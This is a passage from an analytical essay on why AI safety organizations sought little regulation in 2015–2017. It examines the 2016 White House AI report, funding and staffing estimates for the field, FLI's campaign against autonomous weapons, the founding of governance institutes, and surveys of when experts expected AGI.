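A few people did propose binding measures. Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences." Since no test can prove that a learning system will never do something wrong, he suggested licensing AI systems as states license drivers. Another respondent wanted to sort computing systems by risk, require licenses for the riskier ones, and make some of them record every decision, as an aircraft's black box records a flight. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison,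 wanted the law to require openness about what advanced AI systems are for and how they work. To enforce this requirement, he proposed research on detecting hidden systems by the electricity, chips and network capacity they use.

These were outlines, and none defined exactly which systems it would cover. But they show that people could think of licensing, record-keeping and detection in the summer of 2016. The safety organizations could have developed such ideas or asked the government to study them, but they did neither in their submissions.

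The National Science and Technology Council summed up the responses as a general consensus that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at the time. MIRI and FHI were part of that consensus, along with the Chamber of Commerce.

### How the council reasoned about AGI

The council published its report on October 12, 2016, together with a plan for federal AI research. Wright and Hager (2016), in *White House OSTP Report*, counted 23 recommendations in the main report. Most concern matters such as drones, government data, education and the fairness of AI used in courts. The council dealt with AGI in about a page, and its argument has three steps:

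1. AGI is at least decades away. Systems built for single tasks had improved a great deal, but decades of attempts to broaden them into general intelligence had made little progress. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts.
2. In the near to medium term, the right policies are "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears of superintelligence are justified. The government should deal with the security, privacy and safety risks that already exist, and fund research on more advanced AI and how to manage it.
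3. Long-term concerns about superintelligence should therefore have "little impact on current policy."

The council described the possibility of an intelligence explosion that could leave humans extinct, and wrote that it was prudent to pay some attention to it. In a footnote, it added that such an explosion was far from certain and that machine intelligence might instead keep growing gradually after passing the human level.

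Its evidence for the first step was mixed. In a cover letter, two senior White House officials called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years (by 2036). But a survey cited later in the report found that half the AI researchers who answered thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2040. Those researchers could agree with the cover letter only if they placed nearly all of that probability between 2036 and 2040. The council considered such forecasts highly uncertain and reported that expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away.

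### When the policies would differ

Preparing for a danger can take decades, so the conclusion needs the second step even if AGI is decades away. That step was plausible in 2016, because someone who feared extinction and someone who worried only about self-driving cars could both support safety research and want officials who understood AI.

The council recommended a steady increase in AI research, especially basic research, but did not reserve any share for safety, let alone FLI's 5%. A government that took the risk of extinction seriously would probably have wanted to reserve some.

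They might also disagree about whether faster progress is desirable. The council quoted Jason Furman, President Obama's chief economist, who said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. If the fears are unjustified, faster progress brings the benefits sooner, but if they are justified, it may leave less time to learn how to control advanced systems. This conflict already existed in 2016, although federal money could have only a limited effect on the pace because the council expected private companies to lead. The safety organizations did not press the point. FLI asked only that spending on safety grow along with spending on AI.

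The largest difference comes from the time governments need to act. Suppose a treaty on advanced AI would take 15 years to negotiate and put into effect. If AGI might arrive in 20 years, a worried government has to start within five. If AGI cannot arrive for 50 years, the government can wait, and its policies may look like those of an unworried government. The second step is therefore safe only if even the earliest plausible date for AGI leaves enough time to prepare. The council did not estimate how long preparation would take.

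It did propose a way to notice if AGI was getting closer. A subcommittee would watch for milestones and report to senior officials, the government would follow progress in other countries, and companies would tell it when milestones seemed near. Researchers at the workshops had suggested several milestones, including a robot that could do the full range of housework as well as a person, and a program that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Large language models such as GPT-4 could later do all of these language tasks.

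The plan did not cover what the government should do once a milestone was reached. It also depended on companies volunteering information, and the council itself noted that competition might make their laboratories more secretive.

President Obama reasoned similarly in an interview with *Wired*, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He mentioned conversations with Elon Musk and said it would be prudent to look for benchmarks that might show general intelligence coming. If it was three or five decades away, he said, later generations could "see it coming and figure it out."

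Obama's confidence depends on clear signs appearing well before the danger. If Bostrom was right about a fast leap past human intelligence, governments would have little time to pass new laws in the last stage. Earlier milestones could still give warning, but only if governments agreed on what they meant and had prepared a response.

The council wrote that many people compared AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, thought the right comparison was the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that OSTP knew this and wanted to avoid alarming the public.

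Hibbard thought the underestimate had led to weak recommendations. The council wanted transparency from state and local governments that used federal grants to buy AI for important decisions about individuals. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and methods of every advanced AI system, and the government to search for powerful systems as it does for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He wanted the search partly because he recognized that openness might help people build dangerous AI.

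Hibbard gave no date for human-level AI and did not claim it was close. He expected AI to do every job "eventually," and wanted the public to have a say before then. His example shows that a person could want demanding rules in 2016 without expecting human-level AI soon.

### MIRI's verdict and the report on jobs

MIRI called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on AGI "reasonable." It emphasized that the council had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities and ways to manage them. It was also excited that the White House was discussing AGI's effects on society, and expected this to encourage a deeper conversation among AI researchers.

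That is a warm reception for a report that gave MIRI's main concern little influence on policy, but the council had recommended what MIRI wanted, which was research and no broad regulation. The American Action Forum, a think tank wary of government rules, was also pleased, writing in *What's Missing From the White House's Reports on AI* (2016) that "thankfully" the administration was not calling for broad regulation.

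The safety organizations also gained recognition when the council cited FLI's Puerto Rico conference, the survey by Bostrom and a colleague, and a paper on AI predictions that MIRI had helped produce. A White House report with these citations was a success for groups trying to build a research field, though it would have been a defeat for groups seeking new laws.

Officials were bolder about jobs. In a follow-up report in December 2016, the White House wrote that "aggressive policy action" would be needed to help Americans disadvantaged by automation. Forecasts of job losses were also uncertain, but the government already had measures it could expand, such as retraining and unemployment insurance. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream contained solutions for unemployment but only a list of research topics for superintelligence, partly because the people most worried about superintelligence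 had proposed nothing else.

### Parliament, Congress and the 2016 election

The science and technology committee of the British House of Commons published a report on robotics and AI on October 12, the same day the White House released its own. The committee thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole sector, but it wanted scrutiny of AI's ethical, legal and social effects to begin immediately and proposed a standing commission on AI to carry it out.

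A US Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" on November 30. Its witnesses included Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon. Nobody from MIRI, FHI or FLI testified.

By then Donald Trump had won the presidential election, less than four weeks after the council's main report came out. Felten and Lyons left the government, and OSTP had no permanent director for almost two years. In March 2017, three months after the December report had called for action on job losses from AI, the new Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said such losses were 50 to 100 years away and not on his radar.

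The election helps explain why so little came of the inquiry. Even if the safety organizations had asked for a regulatory agency, the new administration would probably have ignored them. But the election cannot explain what they asked for in July 2016, before they knew who would win.

In December 2017, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, and members of both parties introduced the first federal bill devoted to AI. The FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act would have created a committee to advise the secretary of commerce on subjects such as jobs, privacy and bias. It defined AGI in almost the same words as the council had, but placed no duties on anyone building it. Five months earlier, Musk had told the governors that government should learn about AI and have the power to make rules for it. The bill provided only for the learning, and Congress never passed it.

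## Where the field's money and staff went

Safety organizations asked governments for very little between 2015 and 2017, but they could still have been moving money and people toward policy work. Two sets of estimates help check this. Sebastian Farquhar, who worked at FHI, estimated how the field divided its spending from 2014 to 2016, and Stephen McAleese later estimated how it divided its staff in 2022 and 2025.

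### Spending from 2014 to 2016

Farquhar published his estimates in February 2017, and AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) reprints his article. He added up the budgets of organizations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and sorted the money by type of work. He had no category for lobbying, and the closest were outreach and AI strategy (research on politics and governance).

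| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $0.95m | $2.35m | $4.66m |
| AI strategy | $0.80m | $0.93m | $1.50m |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | $0 | $0 | $0.40m |
| Total | $1.75m | $3.28m | $6.56m |
| Strategy as a share of the total | 46% | 28% | 23% |

Spending on strategy nearly doubled between 2014 and 2016, but total spending almost quadrupled, so strategy's share fell by half. Of the $4.81 million the field added over that period, 77% went to technical research and 15% to strategy. Outreach received $170,000 in 2016, less than 3% of the total. Farquhar attributed this mainly to fear of presenting the issue badly.

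The 46% for 2014 mainly reflects the relative size of two small institutes, FHI and MIRI, rather than a decision by the field to prioritize strategy. They did almost all the work that year, FHI mostly on strategy and MIRI on mathematics. The share then fell because companies such as Google DeepMind and the FLI grants, which Musk had largely funded, brought new money into technical research. By 2016 more than 50 organizations had AI safety programs, but only FHI, together with the Oxford–Cambridge center that FLI had helped fund, was doing large-scale work on strategy.

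Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but the table in his article implies 61%. He may have been thinking of 2015, when they grew by 16%. If the 20% figure is right, strategy received about $1.1 million in 2016 and its share fell to about 18%, a steeper decline than the table suggests.

His figures for companies are the weakest. He estimated from conversations how many researchers worked on safety at each company and assumed that each cost $300,000 a year. Several of these researchers had recently left nonprofits, so some of the apparent growth was the same people earning more. If the companies are excluded, strategy's share still falls, from 46% in 2014 to 36% in 2015 and 30% in 2016.

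Farquhar also guessed how quickly FLI's grantees spent their money and what fraction of some organizations' work concerned AI safety. He left out people working on near-term AI policy, so he may have missed some policy work by people who also worried about superintelligence. But his main finding is hard to doubt because the sums were so small. At the rate he used for company researchers, the field's entire 2016 strategy budget would have paid for five people.

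### Staff in 2022 and 2025

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022, 100 of them in non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy. By 2025 the total was 1,100, with 500 in non-technical work. The non-technical share rose from 25% to 45%, which is the kind of change a policy turn should produce.

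Some of this rise may come from more thorough counting. The 2022 figure is from an earlier article, and McAleese included more organizations in the update. On the 2025 list, organizations that already existed in 2022 employ 294 non-technical staff. If they had only 100 in 2022, their non-technical staff has nearly tripled since then. Some of them probably did grow that much, but more likely the first count missed people.

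The 2025 figure also includes government employees: 85 of the non-technical staff work at the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Their jobs reflect how governments responded to AI more than what safety organizations chose to do. Excluding them and the UK institute's 50 technical staff lowers the 2025 non-technical share only to about 43%.

McAleese also drew graphs that go back to 2010 and cover the gap between 2016 and 2022, but they are unreliable for the early years because McAleese assumed that every organization has always had as many staff as it has now. The 2025 list gives the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) 40 people and a founding date of 2018, but GovAI had five full-time researchers in 2018, according to its annual report for that year, and nine in 2020. By the same method, the non-technical organizations founded before 2018 would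 have had 114 staff in 2017, more than the 100 that McAleese estimated for all non-technical work in 2022. When a reader objected that the graph's figure of about 50 technical researchers in 2015 was too high, McAleese agreed.

The two sets of estimates don't show that non-technical work fell to 23% in 2016 and then climbed to 45% in 2025, because the first figure is a share of money and the second a share of staff, and the two can differ widely. If a technical researcher costs $300,000 a year and a non-technical employee $100,000, the 45% of staff who did non-technical work in 2025 would account for only about a fifth of spending, close to strategy's share in 2016. McAleese also counted groups that Farquhar would probably have left out, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which mostly studies the effects of existing AI. Taken separately, McAleese's figures are evidence of a shift toward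 non-technical work between 2022 and 2025, and Farquhar's are evidence that no such shift took place between 2014 and 2016.

### New organizations

McAleese's list includes the year in which each organization began. The text mentions 49 non-technical organizations, but the table has only 45. Counting them by period gives the following:

| Founded | Non-technical | Of these, government bodies | Of these, advocacy groups | Technical |
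|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2018–2019 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2020–2022 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| 2023–2024 | 18 | 3 | 5 | 25 |

The four organizations from 2015–2017 are OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, the AI Now Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. OpenAI was founded to build AI, and Open Philanthropy was already making grants before it became independent in 2017. AI Now has focused mainly on the social effects of existing AI, which leaves the Leverhulme Centre as the only new center for research on AI risk.

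Of the 18 organizations from 2023–2024, three are the government bodies whose staff appear above. The other 15 include MIRI, which McAleese dated to 2024 because it turned to advocacy then, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which is hard to classify as governmental or independent. Excluding those two leaves 13 new non-technical organizations outside government, or about seven a year, compared with little more than one a year in 2015–2017.

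The number of new technical organizations grew almost as fast, however. Non-technical ones made up 40% of those founded in 2015–2017 and 42% of those founded in 2023–2024, so most of the increase in non-technical organizations reflects a growing field rather than a change of direction. The purposes of new organizations changed more clearly. McAleese classified five of those founded in 2023–2024 as advocacy groups, including PauseAI and ControlAI, and none of those founded in 2015–2017.

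A list drawn up in 2025 is also likely to miss organizations that have since closed or merged. Two groups from the earlier period, the Oxford–Cambridge center and a Yale University group that studied the global politics of AI, are absent because they became part of GovAI. Including them would raise the count for 2015–2017 from four to six, but both did research, so the number of advocacy groups would still be zero.

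### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute did run a sustained campaign for government action in these years, against weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. At an AI conference in July 2015, it announced its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, which called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control." The letter's page now lists 34,378 signatures.

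Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) welcomed the decision to set up a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons and offered technical advice. More than 130 leaders of AI and robotics companies signed, including Musk and Demis Hassabis, according to the institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018). That November, Stuart Russell showed UN delegates *Slaughterbots*, a short film he had made with the institute about a future in which such weapons are cheap and nearly impossible to stop. It soon had about 60 million views.

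In 2018 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) organized a pledge in which more than 3,100 people and 240 organizations promised not to help develop or use autonomous weapons. According to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019), FLI also helped organize a two-day meeting in Pretoria for delegates from 20 African countries. The European Parliament cited FLI's open letters in a resolution that asked the UN for a ban. But FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said the UN effort collapsed that year.

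This was clearly policy advocacy, but it cost so little that it would hardly show up in a study of budgets alone. FLI had a core team of six. It spent $2 million in 2017, 61% of it on research and 26% on all its outreach and education, mainly its website and videos. In 2018 it spent $3 million, three-quarters of it on research.

FLI's 2015 letter described autonomous weapons as feasible "within years, not decades." FLI campaigned hard against this danger, which it thought was close, and asked for much less on AGI. This supports the view that timelines determine when people turn to policy. But the weapons campaign had other advantages. FLI could say what it wanted governments to ban and point to treaties against chemical and biological weapons. A UN forum was already discussing autonomous weapons, and an international coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was working for a ban. Anyone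 who wanted an AGI treaty in 2015 would have had none of these advantages, even if they expected AGI soon.

### The first governance institutions

Other exceptions involved research and advice. In early 2017 the Yale group was just starting, and Farquhar said that it and similar groups mostly paid low salaries or none. That July, Open Philanthropy gave $299,320 to support the Yale group's leader, the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* says the money would pay for two full-time research assistants and for Dafoe to spend part of the next year at FHI.

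Two months earlier, Open Philanthropy had given $1,536,222 to UCLA's law school. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, two professors there planned to hire two fellows for three years to do academic research, publish papers and hold workshops. Together the two grants, neither of which was for lobbying, exceeded Farquhar's estimate of what the field spent on strategy in 2016, although the recipients would spend the money over several years.

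The field also lacked people. In 2017, Miles Brundage, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), wrote the *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good through their work. The *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* mentions Farquhar's finding that strategy work was growing slowly, then describes the guide as aiming to bring more people into that work. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems. He recommended that people with research experience do research rather than advocacy for the time being, but also explained how to build a career in government and rise to positions with influence over AI.

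Carrick Flynn, who managed FHI's AI strategy program, gave similar advice that September in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He said efforts to put policy into practice were "mostly stalled" until strategy research advanced. He thought the field might later need a huge mobilization at short notice, and urged people to prepare by seeking influential jobs, especially in the US federal government.

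GovAI brought several of these efforts together. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018), it grew out of the Oxford–Cambridge center, and Bostrom and Dafoe co-directed it. Dafoe drafted a research agenda for AI governance in July 2017 and published it as *AI Governance* (2018) in August of the next year. In 2018 GovAI's researchers also wrote about China's AI plans and the malicious use of AI, and Dafoe spoke at a European Parliament subcommittee hearing.

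Two years later GovAI was still mainly an academic group, and its 2020 output included 15 academic publications. But it also sent the European Commission recommendations on the AI rules the Commission was considering. GovAI believed the proposed measures could reduce risks to Europeans' safety and rights. It was part of FHI, which in 2016 had opposed using long-term concerns as a reason to regulate AI. GovAI's support did not contradict that position, because the Commission's proposals covered existing AI. Still, GovAI had become willing to support regulation publicly more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

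In January 2019, Open Philanthropy made the largest investment, giving Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. The university's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* describes it as the largest American center for AI and policy. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. CSET planned to brief officials, offer them practical policy options and train people for government jobs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The grant averaged $11 million a year, well above Farquhar's estimate for all AI safety work in 2016.

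CSET was a think tank that gave nonpartisan advice and did not campaign for rules on advanced AI. Its funder wanted officials to be well informed before they acted, and worried that CSET might prompt regulation too early.

### A slow policy turn?

These institutions suggest that the field did turn to policy after the attention of 2015–2017, but slowly, and so do the grants of its main funder, Open Philanthropy. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants that the funder made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly to influence AI governance. By the funder's own rough estimates, 22 of them were more than 90% for governance: one from 2016, three from 2017, three from 2018, one from 2019 (the $55 million for CSET) and 14 from 2020. In McAleese's list, seven of the nine organizations founded in 2018–2019 are non-technical, which also suggests a turn to policy.

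The field was therefore working on policy before 2023, but most of this growth came after 2017, and much of it depended on a single funder. Open Philanthropy supported the work at Yale, UCLA, GovAI and CSET, so one organization's decisions can look like a movement. These groups mostly did research, gave advice and trained people. In 2020 Open Philanthropy was still preparing for a policy turn more than carrying one out. It was unsure whether stricter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them, and it was paying researchers to find out which goals were worth pursuing.

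There was no broad policy turn in 2015–2017, but the field's slow growth afterward suggests that elite attention may take several years to have its full effect. Musk's 2015 donation, for example, helped pay for the Oxford–Cambridge center that became GovAI. If other money and interest from those years also took time to produce institutions, the lack of a turn by 2017 does not prove that elite attention was insufficient to cause one. The organizations that turned to policy in 2023 also had access to researchers and Washington contacts that hardly existed in 2016, which would have made the turn easier even if beliefs about timelines had been no different than in 2016.

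## Long timelines as the explanation

In 2016 the White House and FHI both thought that dangerous AI was probably decades away, and both gave this as a reason not to regulate it yet. If the safety organizations generally agreed, their long timelines may explain why they paid for research and academic centers instead of campaigns. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Rules made now will be obsolete when they are needed. In 2016 nobody knew how advanced AI would work or who would build it, so lawmakers would have had to guess what to regulate.
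2. Research and field building have time to pay off. A student who took up AI safety in 2016 could be running a laboratory by 2035 and training students of her own.
3. Waiting costs little. An organization that puts off policy work for ten years will probably still be in time, and it will know better what to ask for.

A rough calculation shows how much timelines could matter to the first step. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI researchers' median answers to one version of the main question gave a 10% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within 15 years, and a 50% chance within 40. If advances in AI make a law obsolete after 15 years, those figures imply a 10% chance that such AI will arrive while the law is still useful. For someone who expects AGI in nine years, the median in MIRI's 2023 poll, the chance is more than 50%.

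But the three steps depend on more than timelines. Technical research can become obsolete too, since methods for controlling the AI of 2016 might not work on its successors. An organization that prefers research must also think that outdated research still does some good, for example by training people, and that outdated rules do not. Waiting does little harm only if politicians will still listen later, and Kingdon's work suggests that they may not.

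### What AI researchers expected

The forecasts that the White House cited came from a survey by FHI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence," their term for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and asked by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such a machine would exist. These are the median answers:

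| Group | Responses | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

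The overall median of 2040 strongly reflects the views of people who were especially interested in AGI. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that the AGI conferences supplied the largest group of respondents and the one most willing to reply, and that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. Their median was 2050. The groups agreed much more closely on when the chance would reach 10%, with medians between 2020 and 2024.

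In May and June 2016, while the White House was holding its workshops, another team that included FHI researchers surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 responded. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, kept the term "high-level machine intelligence" but defined it more strictly, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave such machines a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. The 50% date is later than Müller and Bostrom's, but the definition is harder to meet, so researchers had not necessarily become more cautious.

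The team at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with almost identical questions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, set the three rounds side by side:

| Combined forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines can do every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
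| 10% chance that machines can do every job | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every job | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey had far more respondents (2,778) and drew them from six conferences and journals instead of two. The wider sample probably did not cause the shift, because respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

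The timing fits the explanation well, since many safety organizations turned to policy in the same year. But by the survey's last round, in October 2023, respondents had seen ChatGPT, GPT-4, two famous open letters about AI risk, and months of government activity. Some may have changed their forecasts partly because of the political attention. The survey also cannot show whether researchers changed their minds before the safety organizations did.

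The slower growth of governance work before 2023 is harder to explain by researchers' timelines. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in late 2019 and also found a 50% date of 2060, using a slightly looser definition that accepted "almost every" task. Among those who had also answered in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. In these same years GovAI took shape and Open Philanthropy funded CSET, so governance work could grow without AI researchers expecting AGI sooner.

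The 10% dates undercut the view that waiting carried little risk. In 2016 the 50% date was decades away, but the same forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival within nine years. The 2023 survey's 10% date was slightly later, but it was only four years away because seven years had passed. Someone who worried about small chances of catastrophe could therefore have felt more urgency in 2023 without having changed their forecast.

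### How the questions changed the answers

AI Impacts (2022) asked survey respondents about dates in two ways, as it had in 2016. Some estimated how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others estimated the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The two versions should produce similar forecasts because the answers are points on the same curve, but people given fixed years consistently forecast later dates. In 2016, the median respondent given fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance after 40 years, while the median respondent given fixed years put the chance after 40 years at 30%. In 2023, the two versions produced 50% dates 17 and 34 years away. Grace and her colleagues did not know which version was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

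Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even larger difference. Some respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then when they could replace people in every job. In 2016 the combined forecast was 122 years for every job, compared with 45 for every task. Among respondents asked for probabilities at fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for every task but 0.01% for every job. This makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

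Turning the answers into a single date also takes judgment. Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and there are several ways to do each (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

The change between 2022 and 2023 is more trustworthy than any of the dates, because the questions and most of the method stayed the same. But nobody in 2016 could have learned from these surveys that AGI was 45 years away. People could have cited the 122-year figure to justify waiting or the 10% chance within nine years to justify hurrying.

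The average researcher's forecast may also have had little influence on what safety organizations did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on the panel that spring saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, the same year that Müller and Bostrom's 29 leading experts had named. The two surveys used different questions and definitions, so the matching dates do not mean that opinion stood still. But hundreds of people were working on AI governance by 2026, and organizations that waited for the typical expert to expect AGI within a decade would not have hired them.

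### Karnofsky's 10%

The beliefs of the people who ran and funded the safety organizations are better evidence. In May 2016 Karnofsky explained how he had estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

Karnofsky had considered the surveys with the help of a review by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser, *What do we know about AI timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015). He found the answers from Müller and Bostrom's 29 leading experts most useful. Their median date for a 10% chance was 2024 and their mean was 2034, both within his 20 years. But he gave the surveys little weight because he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. They might also have overlooked how quickly money and people were flowing into AI.

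He relied more on long discussions with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they listed the kinds of reasoning people could do and AI could not, and considered how researchers might close each gap. They wanted to know whether AI would need a separate insight for every ability or a few general methods might be enough.

Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, was some evidence that general methods could work. It had helped cut the error rate on a standard image-recognition test from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. The same approach had improved speech recognition, and in March 2016 it helped the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs of this kind might be enough for transformative AI.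 The six researchers' combined opinions suggested at least a 10% chance of it within 20 years.

This is a weak basis for a forecast, as Karnofsky admitted. His three main advisers were friends of his and not representative of AI researchers, and he could not publish most of the conversations. But he meant "10%" as an actual estimate, and he gave a lower chance, 5% or less, to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

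Karnofsky was equally unpersuaded by confident forecasts that AGI was distant. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and had suggested the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky thought Ng could be right about some forms of AI but found no systematic argument for that view.

### Why 20 years was urgent

Few people would call a one-in-ten chance of transformative AI within 20 years urgent. In a second post that month, Karnofsky wrote that it was urgent "in a sense" for a philanthropist, because philanthropy often takes a very long time to produce results, especially when it helps a research field grow. If a new field takes 20 years to mature and transformative AI might arrive in 20 years, a donor has to start immediately.

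For Karnofsky, the size of the possible harm made up for the low probability. He was willing to fund projects that would probably fail, as long as success would matter enough. He thought the stakes in AI risk were higher than in any of Open Philanthropy's work on US policy, even after allowing for a 90% chance that transformative AI would not come in time to matter. If he had thought the chance of it coming within 20 years was negligible, he would still have worked on AI risk but given it a lower priority.

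His estimate therefore raised AI's priority, but it did not make policy the main activity. What he promised was mostly the time of senior staff, because he knew of few projects that were ready for money. He planned to look for four main kinds of grants:

- support for organizations and researchers who already worked on AI risk
- research on technical problems, such as designing systems that do not tamper with their own reward signals
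- independent analysis of strategy and policy
- fellowships and similar programs to train people who understood both AI and its risks

Karnofsky listed policy as a subject for study. He wanted institutions to work out how governments, companies and researchers should respond to different scenarios, and to look for signs that a scenario was becoming more likely. He did not plan to ask for legislation, and he thought regulating the AI of 2016 would probably do no good.

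He had once thought that technical safety research was probably futile because AI would change too much before it became dangerous. He gave up this view partly because transformative AI would be more likely to resemble existing systems if it arrived within 20 years. The same reasoning should have made him more optimistic about early rules, but he applied it only to research, so something other than timelines must have kept him from supporting rules.

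His case for field building also requires a danger close enough to demand an early start but far enough away for slow efforts to produce results. If he had expected transformative AI within five years, most of the students he wanted to train would have finished too late. He would have had to look for something faster, perhaps policy or direct work with the companies building AI.

### MIRI's shorter timelines in 2017

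MIRI faced a milder version of this choice in April 2017, when it published *2017 Updates and Strategy*. Its senior staff had concluded that AGI might come sooner than they had thought. More money and talent were going into AI, and leading laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI had made AGI their stated goal. AlphaGo had also shown that existing methods could beat the best humans at Go without a new conceptual breakthrough, so fewer breakthroughs might be necessary elsewhere.

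On average, MIRI's researchers thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. But they disagreed about timelines, and collectively they still assigned a "medium-to-high probability" to a world without AGI in 2035.

MIRI concluded that if AGI came soon, few important new developers would have time to appear and the existing ones would have more influence over the outcome, so it should give more attention to its relationships with them. It also concluded that it should change its research, because some slow lines of work might not produce results in time and an early AGI would probably have more in common with the machine learning of 2017.

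MIRI wanted to exchange ideas with OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI and Open Philanthropy. Soares handed over much of the communication with wider audiences so that he could do more research. MIRI had already cut back its general outreach to AI researchers and was spending the time working more closely with people it knew at the big laboratories. It also planned to keep some of its new research private until at least late 2017, to avoid helping anyone build AGI faster. The update contains no plans for influencing governments.

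If shorter timelines make policy work more attractive, MIRI should have moved at least slightly toward it. Instead it concentrated on a few laboratories and funders. Its reasoning about the laboratories suggests why shorter timelines can favor talking to them directly over policy work. Passing a law takes years and requires the agreement of many people who know little about AI, while a researcher who already knows the staff at DeepMind can talk to them next week.

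Still, MIRI's update is only weak evidence against the explanation. Both changes were already under way for other reasons, so it is unclear how much the new timelines contributed to either. MIRI also specialized in technical work and had long left politics to other groups, so a turn to policy was unlikely to begin there.

MIRI's timelines may also have been too long for a proper test. If "medium" means about 50%, its median for AGI was around 2035, 18 years away. If MIRI thought the probability of no AGI by then was higher than 50%, its median was later still. Perhaps policy starts to look attractive only when AGI seems about ten years away, as it did to MIRI by 2023. In that case, nobody at MIRI would have had to respond to the small change of 2017.

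A supporter who doesn't name the threshold in advance can use this defense to dismiss any counterexample, by claiming that the organization's timelines were still too long. A threshold of around ten years makes the explanation testable, but almost no evidence from 2015–2017 bears on it, because the safety organizations' published estimates were longer than ten years.

### Useless early, worthwhile late?

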